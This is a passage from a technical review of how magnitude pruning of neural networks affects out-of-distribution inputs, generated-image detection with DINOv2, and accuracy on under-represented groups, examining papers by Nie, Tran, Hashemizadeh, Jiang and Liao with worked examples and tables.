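The requirement that $\omega$ exceed $C\lVert\delta\rVert$ gets harder to meet as sparsity rises, because $\delta$ gets longer. Each removed weight may be tiny, but removing a million weights of size 0.01 gives a $\delta$ of length 10. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, removing the smallest half removes 7% of the sum of their squares. Removing the smallest 90% removes 56% of it, and $\delta$ is then three quarters as long as the layer's full weight vector.

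With changes that large, the linear approximation can be wrong in several ways. Suppose a signal passes through two weights of 0.1 in successive layers, so that an input of 1 contributes 0.01 to a feature. Deleting both weights removes 0.01, but the approximation adds the effects of deleting each one separately and predicts a change of 0.02. The approximation can also predict no change when there is one. If a neuron's sum is −0.1, ReLU outputs zero and the Jacobian entry for each of its incoming weights is zero. Deleting a weight of −0.3 on an activation of 1 raises the sum to 0.2, so the neuron outputs 0.2 instead of zero.

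The gap can even change sign. Pruning every weight in a network without biases sets all its features to zero, so the squared shift for each input equals the squared length of its features in the dense network. If OOD inputs have shorter features than in-distribution ones, as they did in the later layers of Kang and colleagues' networks, complete pruning shifts the in-distribution inputs more. Such a network could show the expected larger shift for OOD inputs at 50% sparsity and lose it before reaching 100%.

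### Independent reasons to expect a gap

Training constrains a network's outputs only on inputs like those in the training data. A large network's weights can usually move in many directions that hardly change those outputs, and nothing in training limits how much the same moves change the outputs on other inputs. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) used this idea to build an OOD detector in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. They use the training data to approximate the Fisher information matrix, which identifies the weight directions that most affect the network's predictions on those data. For each new input, they then measure how much weight changes perpendicular to those directions can alter the prediction. The detector matched or beat existing methods with less computation.

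The idea explains pruning only if $\delta$ lies mostly in directions that training left free. In the minimum-norm example, where the training input was (1, 0.2) and pruning deleted the second weight, 96% of the squared length of $\delta$ lay in the one direction that leaves the training output unchanged. Whether this holds in a real network has to be measured, since magnitude pruning uses no data. If a network keeps its test accuracy after pruning, that is some evidence that $\delta$ has little effect on ordinary inputs, but there is no corresponding reason to expect little effect on unfamiliar ones.

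The argument is weaker than it looks because training a network to fit an output doesn't necessarily make that output insensitive to the weights. If a linear neuron's weights change by $\delta$, its output for $x$ changes by exactly $\delta \cdot x$, whether or not $x$ was in the training set. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* (2024), an earlier paper by much of the same group as Nie and colleagues, has this problem. It defines an input's overall sensitivity as the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, and presents a theorem that this sum is lower on average for photographs than for generated images if the network was trained on many photographs. For a linear layer with $k$ outputs, the sum is $k\lVert x\rVert^2$, which doesn't depend on the weights. If the generated images had lower contrast than the photographs, the inequality would fail however long the network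 was trained. The theorem therefore needs conditions that its statement leaves out.

Measurements by Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) give better support. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they compared how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, for in-distribution, near-OOD and far-OOD images. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, near-OOD images show similar kinds of object, and far-OOD images include digits and textures. The largest curvature in any direction for that classifier was 203 on in-distribution images, 1,228 on near-OOD images and 3,417 on far-OOD images. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the sum of the curvatures over all weights was 1.7 times the in-distribution value on near-OOD images and 2.3 times on far-OOD images. With CIFAR-100, however, that sum was almost the same for both OOD sets, at about 2.4 times the in-distribution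 value.

These are standard OOD benchmarks, and the measurement involves no pruning, so it avoids the circularity. But it concerns loss rather than features, and it isn't specific to the pruning direction. Suppose a network has two weights whose curvatures are 1 and 1 on ordinary inputs, and 10 and 0.5 on unfamiliar ones. The sum is about five times as large on the unfamiliar inputs, but if pruning removes only the second weight, the relevant curvature is half as large on them. The results of Park and colleagues predict the average response to random changes in the weights, so they apply to pruning only if $\delta$ behaves roughly like a random direction.

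### The test on DINOv2

Nie and colleagues tested their idea on DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta that was trained without labels and turns a picture into a list of features. The version they mainly used, ViT-L/14, has 24 transformer blocks. Each block contains an attention module, which combines information from different parts of the picture, and two fully connected layers. They set the smallest 90% of the weights in the 16th block's second fully connected layer to zero and did not retrain the network. That layer holds about a third of the weights in a standard transformer block, so they removed only a little over 1% of the network's weights.

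They then ran each picture through the dense and the pruned encoder and used the cosine similarity of the two sets of features as its score. A low score means pruning rotated the features a lot, and the detector labels such a picture as generated. They measured how well the scores separate photographs from generated images with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen generated image (50% for guessing).

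On a benchmark of ImageNet photographs and images from nine generators, the average AUROC was 92.20%, ranging from 85.74% to 96.47% by generator. It was 91.66% on pictures of bedrooms and about 90% on frames from the video generators Sora and Open-Sora. Results were weaker on two other collections, measured by accuracy at a fixed threshold. Accuracy was 76.69% on DRCT-2M, which covers many versions of the Stable Diffusion generator, and 59.17% on Chameleon, a set of generated images that human annotators had mistaken for photographs. None of the existing detectors reached 64% on Chameleon.

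Nie and colleagues call the pruning data-free, but they chose settings such as which block to prune using a thousand photographs and some images from an older generator, ProGAN. The headline figures therefore come from a pruning selected to separate the groups well. They are good evidence that a large gap can exist, but weaker evidence of what a typical pruning does.

The ablations, which vary one part of the method at a time, help show how much the gap depends on removing small weights. The table also includes results from *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection*, which tested the same encoder on the same nine generators but added random noise to the weights instead of removing any.

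| Change to the encoder | Average AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights of one layer set to zero | 92.20% | Nie and colleagues |
| Random weights set to zero | 86.29% | Nie and colleagues |
| Largest weights set to zero | 83.69% | Nie and colleagues |
| Smallest weights replaced by random noise | 86.03% | Nie and colleagues |
| Gaussian noise added in the first 19 blocks | 87.99% | *Epistemic Uncertainty* |
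| Uniform noise added instead | 89.06% | *Epistemic Uncertainty* |
| Random units switched off (dropout) | 81.63% | *Epistemic Uncertainty* |

Removing the smallest weights worked best, but all the other disturbances also separated the groups well. Most of the effect seems to come from generated images being more sensitive to many kinds of weight changes, as Park and colleagues' curvature measurements would suggest. Pruning and noise rank the five encoders that appear in both papers in the same order, from the smallest DINOv2 (74.01% with pruning, 72.83% with noise) up to ViT-L/14. The largest DINOv2 did somewhat worse than ViT-L/14 in both. Nie and colleagues suggest that pruning one layer of such a large network barely affects its final features.

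The remaining advantage of the smallest weights could come from the direction of the disturbance or just from its size. If the weights are normally distributed, deleting the smallest 90% of a layer removes 56% of the sum of squares, deleting a random 90% removes 90%, and deleting the largest 90% removes almost all of it. A larger disturbance may also damage the features of photographs, which would narrow the gap. A fair comparison would match the length of $\delta$, or at least the average shift on photographs, across the groups.

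The gap also depends on which block is pruned and where the features are compared. Pruning the last block separated the two groups much less well, probably because it directly damaged the features of photographs. Removing the entire second block made the groups indistinguishable. With the standard pruning, Nie and colleagues measured an AUROC of 79.92% one block after the pruned one, 71.48% a block later, and 92.20% at the final block. The rise towards the end suggests that later blocks contribute much of the separation. The one-layer formula gives the exact shift in the pruned layer's own output, however many weights pruning removes, because the layer is linear in its weights.

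The experiment also falls outside the range where the proposition is strongest. The proposition guarantees a gap when $\delta$ is short, but the detector performed well over a wide range of sparsities and deteriorated when pruning removed too little to change the features noticeably. At the threshold used to separate the groups, a cosine similarity of 0.943, the dense and pruned features are about 19 degrees apart. The linear approximation may still describe the shift reasonably well there, but the experiment did not test this.

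### Are generated images out-of-distribution for DINOv2?

Nie and colleagues say that photographs dominate the encoder's training data and that synthetic images are rare or atypical in it. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* makes the stronger claim that DINOv2 saw only natural images. Either way, generated images come from a different distribution than the training data. Almost any picture collected in a new way does too, so what matters is how different the images are to the encoder.

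The evidence on that is mixed. The earlier paper used DINOv2's own features to measure how far each generator's images, as a group, lay from photographs. Its noise-based detector worked better on generators whose images lay farther away, as one would expect if sensitivity grew with distribution shift. But Nie and colleagues found that large vision models had similarly low losses on photographs and generated images, so by that measure the models handled both well. The poor result on Chameleon fits the view that the degree of shift matters more than whether a picture came from a generator.

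Other properties of the images could also produce the gap. Generators leave traces in fine texture and in the relations between neighbouring pixels, and several detectors rely on these traces. The CLIP encoder showed a smaller gap than DINOv2 at the same model size. CLIP learned from captions, so its features may reflect content more than fine detail. An earlier detector called RIGID perturbs the image instead of the weights, because a little noise was found to change the features of generated images more than those of photographs. It reached 83.58% on the nine-generator benchmark. If the features of generated images are also sensitive to changes in the input, their sensitivity to pruning may have little to do with which weights training left unconstrained.

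Testing natural photographs of unfamiliar subjects would help separate these explanations. If distribution shift causes the gap, the features of satellite images or X-rays should also shift more than those of everyday photographs, even though they contain no traces of a generator. A second test would use an encoder trained on many generated images. Nie and colleagues expect their method to weaken as such images become common in training data, and a clear weakening would support their explanation.

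### Pruning scores and pruned copies as anomaly detectors

Two older studies used pruning to flag unusual inputs to small image classifiers. *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks* (Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues, 2022) builds on SNIP, a pruning rule that scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to it. That product is a first-order estimate of how much deleting the weight would change the loss. The paper's detector, SensNorm, keeps the sign of each score and computes the scores on the training data and on each incoming batch of images. It divides the difference between each weight's two scores by how much that weight's score normally varies between training batches, then flags the incoming batch if the scaled differences are large overall.

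For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, SensNorm perfectly separated batches of 100 house-number or CIFAR-100 images from in-distribution batches. With single images, its AUROC fell to 93.7% on house numbers and 85.2% on CIFAR-100. GradNorm, a detector based on gradients alone, scored 96.7% and 85.2%, so multiplying by the weights did not improve detection on single images.

SensNorm shows that unfamiliar inputs produce a different pattern of scores, but the asymmetry requires them to be more sensitive along $\delta$. SensNorm flags unusually low scores as readily as unusually high ones, and it uses all the weights, including the large ones that magnitude pruning would keep. Ayle and colleagues didn't use it to compare dense and pruned features, so it provides only indirect evidence of this greater sensitivity.

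In *GGT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared the predictions of a dense classifier with those of many pruned copies. They chose which connections to keep by drawing sparse random graphs, without regard to weight size, and retrained each copy at about 95% sparsity. An input's label change rate is the share of copies that give it a different label than the dense network does. Adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make the classifier err, changed label more than 5 times as often as normal images on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 times as often on SVHN, the house-number dataset. A detector based on this rate caught roughly 94% of the adversarial images on each dataset, using about 30 copies per image on average.

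One of their control groups makes these results weaker evidence about distribution shift. In-distribution test images that the dense network had misclassified also changed label often, and the detector separated them from normal images with an AUROC of 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and about 91% on SVHN. A high label change rate therefore seems to mark inputs that are hard for the classifier, whatever their origin. Low confidence is only part of the explanation, because the detector still caught 94.3% and 91.7% of adversarial inputs that the dense network classified with confidence above 0.9.

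Removing weights doesn't seem to be essential here either. Chen and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that makes small random changes to a network without pruning it. The better variant of the earlier method separated misclassified images almost as well, with AUROCs of 92.4% and 89.0%, but did clearly worse on most kinds of adversarial input. The pruned copies were also retrained, so some of their disagreement may come from retraining. More recent experiments on DINOv2 apply the same basic idea to a far larger network, but they compare features instead of labels and test generated images instead of adversarial ones, so they don't replicate the 2021 result.

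## The loss argument: gradients and curvature of under-represented groups

Another line of theory is based on the loss instead of the features. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) divide the data into groups, such as faces with the same ethnicity label. They argue that pruning harms some groups more than others because, at the trained weights, the loss of a small group tends to be steeper and more sharply curved than the loss of a large one. All of these groups appear in the training data, so the argument is about the long tail, and applying it to OOD inputs requires a further step.

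### The bound on a group's excess loss

Write $R(a)$ for the excess loss of group $a$ and $g_a$ for the gradient of the group's mean loss at the dense weights. The Hessian $H_a$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, which records how it curves in every direction. With $\delta$ again standing for the removed weights, a Taylor expansion gives

$$R(a) = -g_a \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_a\,\delta + O(\lVert\delta\rVert^3)$$

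The slope term, $-g_a \cdot \delta$, can be positive or negative. If it is negative, shrinking each weight slightly lowers the group's loss.

Tran and colleagues replace each term with the largest value it could take. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and the curvature along $\delta$ is never larger than the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\lambda(H_a)$. Hence

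$$R(a) \le \lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(H_a)\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + O(\lVert\delta\rVert^3)$$

If the gradient norm is 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 4 and $\delta$ has length 0.2, the excess loss is at most 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18, ignoring the remainder. Pruning gives the same $\delta$ for every group, so the bound differs between groups only through the gradient norm, the eigenvalue and the remainder.

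### Why a small group can have a large gradient

At a minimum of the training loss, the overall gradient is zero. That gradient is the average of the group gradients, weighted by group size. For two groups with $n_a$ and $n_b$ examples,

$$n_a\,g_a + n_b\,g_b = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_a = -\frac{n_b}{n_a}\,g_b$$

The smaller of two groups has a gradient at least as large as the other's (Proposition 1 of the paper). If the groups have 900 and 100 examples, the smaller group's gradient is nine times as long. Once training has converged, any small step that lowers the minority's mean loss by 0.9 raises the majority's by 0.1, and these changes cancel in the total loss because the majority has nine times as many examples.

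Because of the minus sign, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so to first order any pruning that raises one group's loss lowers the other's. The proposition implies that the minority's loss changes more than the majority's, but not that it increases.

Suppose pruning deletes a single weight $w$, and each group's mean loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - t)^2$, where $t$ is the value of $w$ that minimizes that group's loss. If the majority group makes up 90% of the data, training sets $w$ to the weighted average of the two groups' values of $t$.

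| Best value for majority | Best value for minority | Trained weight | Majority's excess loss | Minority's excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.005 | +0.095 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | +0.015 | −0.085 |

In both rows, the gradient norm is 0.1 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority, each group's curvature is 1, and the average rise in loss is 0.005. The upper bounds on excess loss are also the same, at 0.015 for the majority and 0.095 for the minority. Yet deleting the weight raises only the minority's loss in the first row and only the majority's in the second, so we can't infer from the bounds which group has the larger excess loss.

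If the direction of $\delta$ were unrelated to the group gradients, the slope term would be as likely to lower a group's loss as to raise it. Any systematic harm to small groups would then have to come from curvature, or from a tendency of pruning to remove weights that matter more for small groups. The first row shows how pruning could have this tendency, since the weight there is small because only a tenth of the examples benefit from it.

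Mixed effects of this kind occur in practice. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports the effects of removing layers from Whisper, a speech-recognition model. Removing the top two encoder layers lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%. The rate for Native American speakers fell by 2.5 percentage points, while the rate for Black speakers, already the highest at 27.2%, rose by 0.9 points. Deeper pruning raised the error rate for every group, and at one such level the rate for Black speakers reached 34.3%. Removing whole layers is too large a change for a Taylor expansion to approximate, so these results are analogous to the loss argument but don't test it.

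### More than two groups, and weight decay

The inverse relation between group size and gradient size is guaranteed only when a dataset has exactly two groups. For example, in a model with one weight and three groups of 50, 30 and 20 examples, gradients of 0.6, −1 and 0 cancel because 50 × 0.6 = 30 × 1, so the smallest group can have a gradient of zero. One version of the paper states the proposition for any two groups in a dataset, but its proof covers only datasets with exactly two groups. Tran and colleagues restrict the proposition to that case in the conference version.

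What survives with more groups is a cap. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the training data, the cancellation requires

$$\lVert g\rVert \le \frac{1-p}{p} \times (\text{largest gradient norm among the other groups})$$

A group with 42% of the data can have a gradient at most 1.4 times as long as the longest gradient among the other groups. For a group with 7%, the limit is about 13 times. The limit is higher for smaller groups, but their gradients do not have to be large.

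Tran and colleagues trained with weight decay, which adds $\alpha\theta$ to the training gradient, so the weighted sum of the group gradients is now $-\alpha\theta$ instead of zero. Every group could then have the same gradient, $-\alpha\theta$, regardless of size. Because the average loss would fall if the weights grew, deleting weights raises it by $\alpha\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ to first order. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.0001$ and a $\delta$ of length 10, the increase is only 0.01.

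### Curvature, uncertainty and error

Theorem 2 of the paper concerns the other half of the bound. It covers classifiers with two classes, where the network computes a raw score $z$ and converts it into a probability $q$ for class 1. Keeping score and probability apart, which the paper's notation does not, the result is

$$\lambda(H_a) \le \text{average over the group of}\;\; q(1-q)\,\lVert\nabla z\rVert^2 + |q-y|\,\lVert\nabla^2 z\rVert$$

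Here $y$ is the correct answer (0 or 1), $\nabla z$ is how fast the score changes with each weight, and $\lVert\nabla^2 z\rVert$ is the score's largest curvature, ignoring sign. The factor $q(1-q)$ measures closeness to the decision boundary, and falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99. The factor $|q-y|$ is the size of the error.

Uncertainty and error are different kinds of difficulty. A linear score has no curvature of its own, so only the first part of the bound remains. An example that the classifier gets confidently wrong, with a probability of 0.01 for the correct class, then contributes as little curvature as one it gets confidently right, with a probability of 0.99, but its gradient is 99 times as large. Pruning can change the loss on the misclassified example a great deal, but it cannot reduce accuracy there because the predicted label is already wrong. Small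 changes in the weights mainly flip the predicted labels of examples near the boundary, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The curvature bound depends on how strongly the score responds to the weights as well as on how close the input is to the boundary, so an input farther from the boundary can have higher curvature. For a linear score, the strength of that response is the length of the input. An input of length 3 with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.81 to the curvature, compared with 0.25 for an input of length 1 on the boundary.

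### Inputs that had no part in training

Tran and colleagues analyse only groups in the dataset, so extending their equations to OOD inputs is an inference. An OOD distribution supplies no training examples, so its share $p$ is zero and its gradient is not part of the sum that training drives to zero. As $p$ approaches zero, the cap above grows without limit, so training places no upper limit on how steep the loss is for OOD inputs.

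Even without a limit on the slope, the slope may be shallow, and pruning may raise or lower the error. In the ridge example, deleting the small weight raised the error on unfamiliar data if the second input mattered there and lowered it if the input was irrelevant. The slope of the error with respect to that weight is −1.82 in the first case and +0.18 in the second, while the curvature is the same in both. Park and colleagues measured sharper curvature on OOD images, which is stronger evidence for the curvature half of the extension than any available for the slope half.

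Like any argument about loss, the extension does not cover images from unseen classes. It does apply to new images from groups that were in the training set, though less obviously, because those images did not contribute to the training loss either. Their gradients resemble the training gradients only to the extent that the network generalises, and it may not generalise well for a small group.

### The UTKFace experiment

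UTKFace contains more than 20,000 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. About 42% of the images were labelled White, 19% Black, 15% Asian, 15% Indian and 7% Others. Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 classifier, which has about 11 million weights, to predict the ethnicity label. They then removed between 10% and 90% of the weights, smallest first, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

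The dense network was accurate on the White group, and pruning barely changed that accuracy, even raising it at high sparsity. The dense network was much less accurate on the Others group, and pruning lowered that accuracy drastically. The gradient norm was small for White and large for Others, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was higher for groups with lower accuracy. Tran and colleagues show these results in bar charts without printed values, on axes that run to 30 for gradient norms and 2,000 for eigenvalues.

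Numbers on that scale make the bound too loose to predict actual losses. With an eigenvalue of 500 and a $\delta$ of length 1, the curvature term alone is 250, whereas a classifier that spreads its probability evenly over five classes has a loss of only 1.6. The experiment therefore supports an association between gradients, curvature and harm across five groups, but it doesn't confirm that the bound describes how much each group is harmed.

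There is also a problem with the groups. They are the same as the classes that the network predicts, so a change in the network's preference for one label would produce the same pattern. A network that labelled every face White would score 100% on the White group and 0% on the rest. If pruning made the network fall back on its most common answer, White accuracy would rise and the other accuracies would fall, whatever the gradients were. (Tran and colleagues cite concurrent work that found a similar pattern in recall, the share of a class's examples that a classifier identifies.)

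Another of their experiments gives better evidence that group size affects the gradient, because it changes the size without changing the faces. They repeated one group's images 5, 10 or 20 times in the training data of a ResNet-50 classifier. UTKFace has similar numbers of men and women, yet without repetition the male group had the larger gradient norm. With enough repetition, its norm fell below the female group's. Similarly, three of nine age groups each had the smallest norm once they were large enough. The experiment measured gradients at the end of training, so it supports the link from size to gradient but not from gradient to harm after pruning.

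### Retraining with equal losses

If unequal gradients and curvatures cause the unequal harm, forcing them to be equal during training could reduce it. That requires computing Hessians for every group throughout training, so Tran and colleagues also propose a simpler version, which requires each group's mean loss to equal the overall mean loss. The training algorithm gives each group's constraint a weight and adjusts it according to how far the group's loss is from the overall mean. The full version took more than ten times as long as the simpler one.

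They also call it fairer, but their accuracy results are mixed. On SVHN house numbers, the gap between the best and worst class was 12.7 points with the full version and 19.7 with the version that needs less computation. On gender in UTKFace, the gap was 4.6 points with the full version and 2.3 with the lighter one.

Charts for larger networks show that retraining before pruning, after pruning or both times narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. Tran and colleagues give exact figures for a small five-layer network that predicts ethnicity, with the groups defined by age.

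| Retraining for equal losses | Accuracy, 30% sparsity | Gap between groups, 30% sparsity | Accuracy, 90% sparsity | Gap between groups, 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 17.9 points | 55.9% | 13.4 points |
| Before pruning | 53.9% | 18.9 points | 54.0% | 23.8 points |
| After pruning | 53.8% | 17.2 points | 47.2% | 5.0 points |
| Before and after | 52.5% | 17.0 points | 48.4% | 7.3 points |

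At 90% sparsity, retraining after pruning reduced the gap from 13.4 points to 5.0 but lowered overall accuracy by 8.7 points. Retraining only before pruning made the gap much wider. The top row also fits the main argument poorly. In this experiment the groups are not the classes, and without any remedy the gap was smaller at 90% sparsity than at 30%.

### Constraining the change in accuracy

*Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) objects that equalising losses ignores how well the dense network did on each group. Suppose the dense network scores 90% on one group and 60% on another, and the pruned network scores 60% on both. The pruned scores are equal, but pruning lowered the first group's score by 30 points and didn't change the second's.

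They instead measure each group's excess accuracy gap, which is the group's drop in accuracy minus the overall drop. If overall accuracy falls by 2 points and a group's falls by 5, its excess gap is 3 points. Training must keep every group's excess gap below a chosen tolerance. Because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, the method uses losses to adjust the network's weights and measured accuracies to adjust how strongly each constraint is enforced. A training batch may contain very few examples from a small group, so the method estimates accuracy from the last 40 examples of each group. The method adds very little training time.

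Hashemizadeh and colleagues tested the method on UTKFace with MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier. They pruned it gradually over 15 passes through the data, then trained it for 45 more. The table gives accuracies for the largest and smallest groups at 92.5% sparsity, averaged over five runs.

| Network | White, training images | Others, training images | White, new images | Others, new images |
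|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 99.8% | 99.5% | 90.6% | 29.2% |
| Pruned, ordinary training | 96.8% | 69.4% | 86.3% | 28.5% |
| Pruned, equal losses | 95.9% | 82.5% | 85.1% | 30.9% |
| Pruned, limited excess gaps | 93.2% | 95.4% | 85.5% | 31.8% |

On the training images, Others lost 30 points under ordinary pruning and White lost only 3. Limiting the excess gaps reduced the loss for Others to about 4 points, while White lost more than under ordinary training. The limit clearly worked on the training data, which shows that a network with 7.5% of its weights has enough capacity to fit the smallest group.

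On new images, ordinary pruning lowered accuracy on Others by only 0.7 points, well within the variation between runs, so there was little harm to repair. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points for White and 6.9 for Indian. The dense network had labelled nearly every training image of Others correctly but only 29% of the new ones, so much of what pruning destroyed was probably memorised answers that had never helped with unfamiliar faces. The dense network's near-perfect training accuracy on all five groups also suggests that its training gradients were small for every group, so a nine-to-one ratio between two groups' gradients might have meant little.

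The remedies generalised poorly. On the training images, the difference between the most and least affected groups fell from 28.2 points with ordinary training to 14.6 with equal losses and 3.5 with limited excess gaps. On new images, it rose from 6.1 points to 9.0 and 8.0 respectively. The worst-affected group did slightly better under the constraint, with an excess gap of 1.3 points instead of 2.5. On CIFAR-100, with each of the 100 classes as a group, the constraint reduced the difference from 3.7 to 2.4 points in training but only from 26.2 to 25.0 on new images. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that every method they considered, including their own, fails to mitigate these disparities on unseen data.

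Much of the UTKFace result may depend on one label, "Others", a catch-all category that an earlier team left out of its experiments as ambiguous. When Hashemizadeh and colleagues removed it, ordinary training after pruning already produced networks with low disparity.

They also trained networks to predict gender and measured the harm by race, which avoids the problem of the groups also being the classes. The table compares the drops in accuracy on new images for the two tasks, again after ordinary training at 92.5% sparsity. The drops are calculated from the reported accuracies, and the shares are from Tran and colleagues.

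| Group | Share of data | Points lost, predicting race | Points lost, predicting gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42% | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Black | 19% | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Asian | 15% | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Indian | 15% | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Others | 7% | 0.7 | 2.2 |

Neither column shows larger losses for smaller groups. The two studies used different networks, and Hashemizadeh and colleagues kept training while they pruned, which may have repaired damage that pruning in a single step would leave. But in the gender task the dense network scored 89.5% on new images of Others, so that group had plenty of accuracy to lose, and pruning still reduced its accuracy less than the White group's.

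## Are rare features stored in small weights?

The two-group example showed how a weight can end up small because few examples benefit from it. If trained networks generally work this way, magnitude pruning harms performance on rare kinds of example because it removes the weights they depend on. The evidence that pruning changes a network more on rare examples is considerably better than the evidence that this happens because their features depend on small weights.

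### A pruned copy that finds the long tail

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of features, without labels. It makes two randomly altered versions of each image, such as different crops, and adjusts the weights so the two versions get similar features and different images get different ones.

If a few kinds of image dominate the training data, they also dominate these adjustments. The usual remedies, such as showing rare classes more often, require labels. In *Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead used pruning to find the rare images. SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, passes both versions of an image through the same encoder. Their method passes one version through the dense encoder and the other through a copy without its smallest weights. They removed 90% of the weights for CIFAR images and 30%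 for ImageNet images, and chose which weights to remove again at the start of each pass through the data.

If pruning barely changes an image's features, the two versions still match and the loss is about the same as in SimCLR. A larger change makes them match less well, which raises the loss and gives the image more influence on the next update. Rare images should therefore have more influence on training, provided that pruning changes their features most.

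Jiang and colleagues checked this on a long-tail version of CIFAR-100, in which the largest class has 500 training images and the smallest has 5. At various points in training, they picked out the 1% of test images whose features changed direction most when the network was pruned. More of these images came from the third of classes with the fewest training images than from the third with the most, and the rarest third's share tended to grow as training went on. The tendency is moderate, since all the shares on their chart lie between about 20% and 45%, and equal sensitivity would put each group near 33%. The network had not seen these images in training, so the result doesn't depend on memorised examples.

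To see whether the rare classes benefited, they froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features (a linear probe), using either a full, balanced set of labelled images or 1% of it. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with SimCLR, in percentage points, for classes with many, a medium number or few training images.

| Dataset | Labels for the probe | Many | Medium | Few |
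|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tail CIFAR-10 | All | +8.3 | +5.6 | +4.9 |
| Long-tail CIFAR-10 | 1% | +0.5 | +2.0 | +8.6 |
| Long-tail CIFAR-100 | All | +8.4 | +7.9 | +8.7 |
| Long-tail CIFAR-100 | 1% | −1.0 | +3.5 | +4.6 |
| Long-tail ImageNet-100 | All | +0.6 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Long-tail ImageNet-100 | 1% | −0.1 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

With 1% of the labels, the gains were mostly in the rare classes, as the idea predicts. With all the labels, common classes gained about as much as rare ones on CIFAR-100 and more on CIFAR-10. The method also raised accuracy from 62.8% to 66.3% on ordinary CIFAR-100, which has equal-sized classes. Training against a pruned copy therefore seems to improve features in general, so only part of the benefit can come from finding rare classes.

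None of this shows that the small weights matter in particular, because rare classes might be sensitive to many kinds of disturbance, as generated images were in the DINOv2 tests. Jiang and colleagues tried switching off a random 90% of the units (dropout) instead of pruning, and accuracy fell to 22%, far below SimCLR's. But training with that much dropout often failed to converge, probably because it badly damaged the features of every image. A fairer control would again match the average feature shift that pruning causes.

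### How frequency could set the size of a weight

*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that would put rare features in small weights. The paper analyses synthetic data from a sparse-coding model, in which each input is a sequence of tokens and each token is the sum of a few features plus random noise. The $d$ possible features are fixed, mutually perpendicular directions in the input space. Feature $j$ occurs with a probability proportional to its frequency $\epsilon_j$. Two inputs form a matching pair if they contain the same features with the same signs but different noise.

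The network has one attention module, which mixes the tokens, followed by one layer of $m$ neurons. Each neuron's weights form a vector in the input space, and the neuron's coefficient on a feature is how far that vector points along the feature. Training includes weight decay and, in the proof, goes through three stages.

In the first stage, each training step multiplies a neuron's coefficient on feature $j$ by at least about

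$$1 - a + \epsilon_j\, b$$

where $a$ comes from weight decay and $b$ is the same for every feature. Coefficients on noise directions are multiplied only by about $1-a$, so they shrink. The features grow because matching inputs share them, and the noise doesn't because matching inputs have different noise. If we ignore decay and set $b$ to 0.001, a feature with frequency 1 grows about 148-fold in 5,000 steps. One with frequency 0.1 grows by about 65%.

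In the second stage, neurons that happened to start out well aligned with just one feature lock on to it. Liao and colleagues call these lucky neurons. Ordinary neurons pick up mixtures of features. In the third stage, growth levels off and the weights settle. Theorem 3.1 describes the result. Each neuron ends up dominated by some set of features, and its coefficient $c_j$ on a feature $j$ in that set satisfies

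$$\frac{\epsilon_j}{\epsilon_{\max}}\cdot\frac{\tau}{\Xi}\ \le\ c_j\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon_j}{\epsilon_{\max}}\cdot\tau$$

Here $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the frequency of the most common feature, and $\tau$ is the temperature used in the loss. The width of the range depends on $\Xi = d^{\,C-(\epsilon_{\min}/\epsilon_{\max})^2}$, where $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest feature and $C$ is defined by $m = d^{\,C}$.

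Suppose the rarest feature is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. The largest possible coefficient is then $\tau$ for the common feature and $0.1\tau$ for the rare one. If each neuron had its largest possible coefficient, the weight vector of a neuron devoted to the rare feature would be a tenth as long as that of a neuron devoted to the common feature, and magnitude pruning would remove the rare feature's neuron first.

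But the theorem doesn't determine where in its range a neuron's coefficient falls, and the ranges are very wide. With 100 features and 10,000 neurons, $C$ is 2 and $\Xi$ is about 9,550, so coefficients can lie anywhere from about $0.0001\tau$ to $\tau$ for the common feature and from about $0.00001\tau$ to $0.1\tau$ for the rare one. A neuron for the common feature could therefore have a coefficient of $0.001\tau$ while a neuron for the rare feature has $0.1\tau$, and pruning would remove the common feature's neuron first. These figures are only illustrative, because the theorem is about very large $d$ and leaves out constant factors. The two ranges overlap whenever $\Xi$ is larger than the ratio between the frequencies.

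The theorem also concerns how many neurons specialise. It guarantees each feature at least about

$$m\, d^{-(\epsilon_{\max}/\epsilon_{\min})^2}$$

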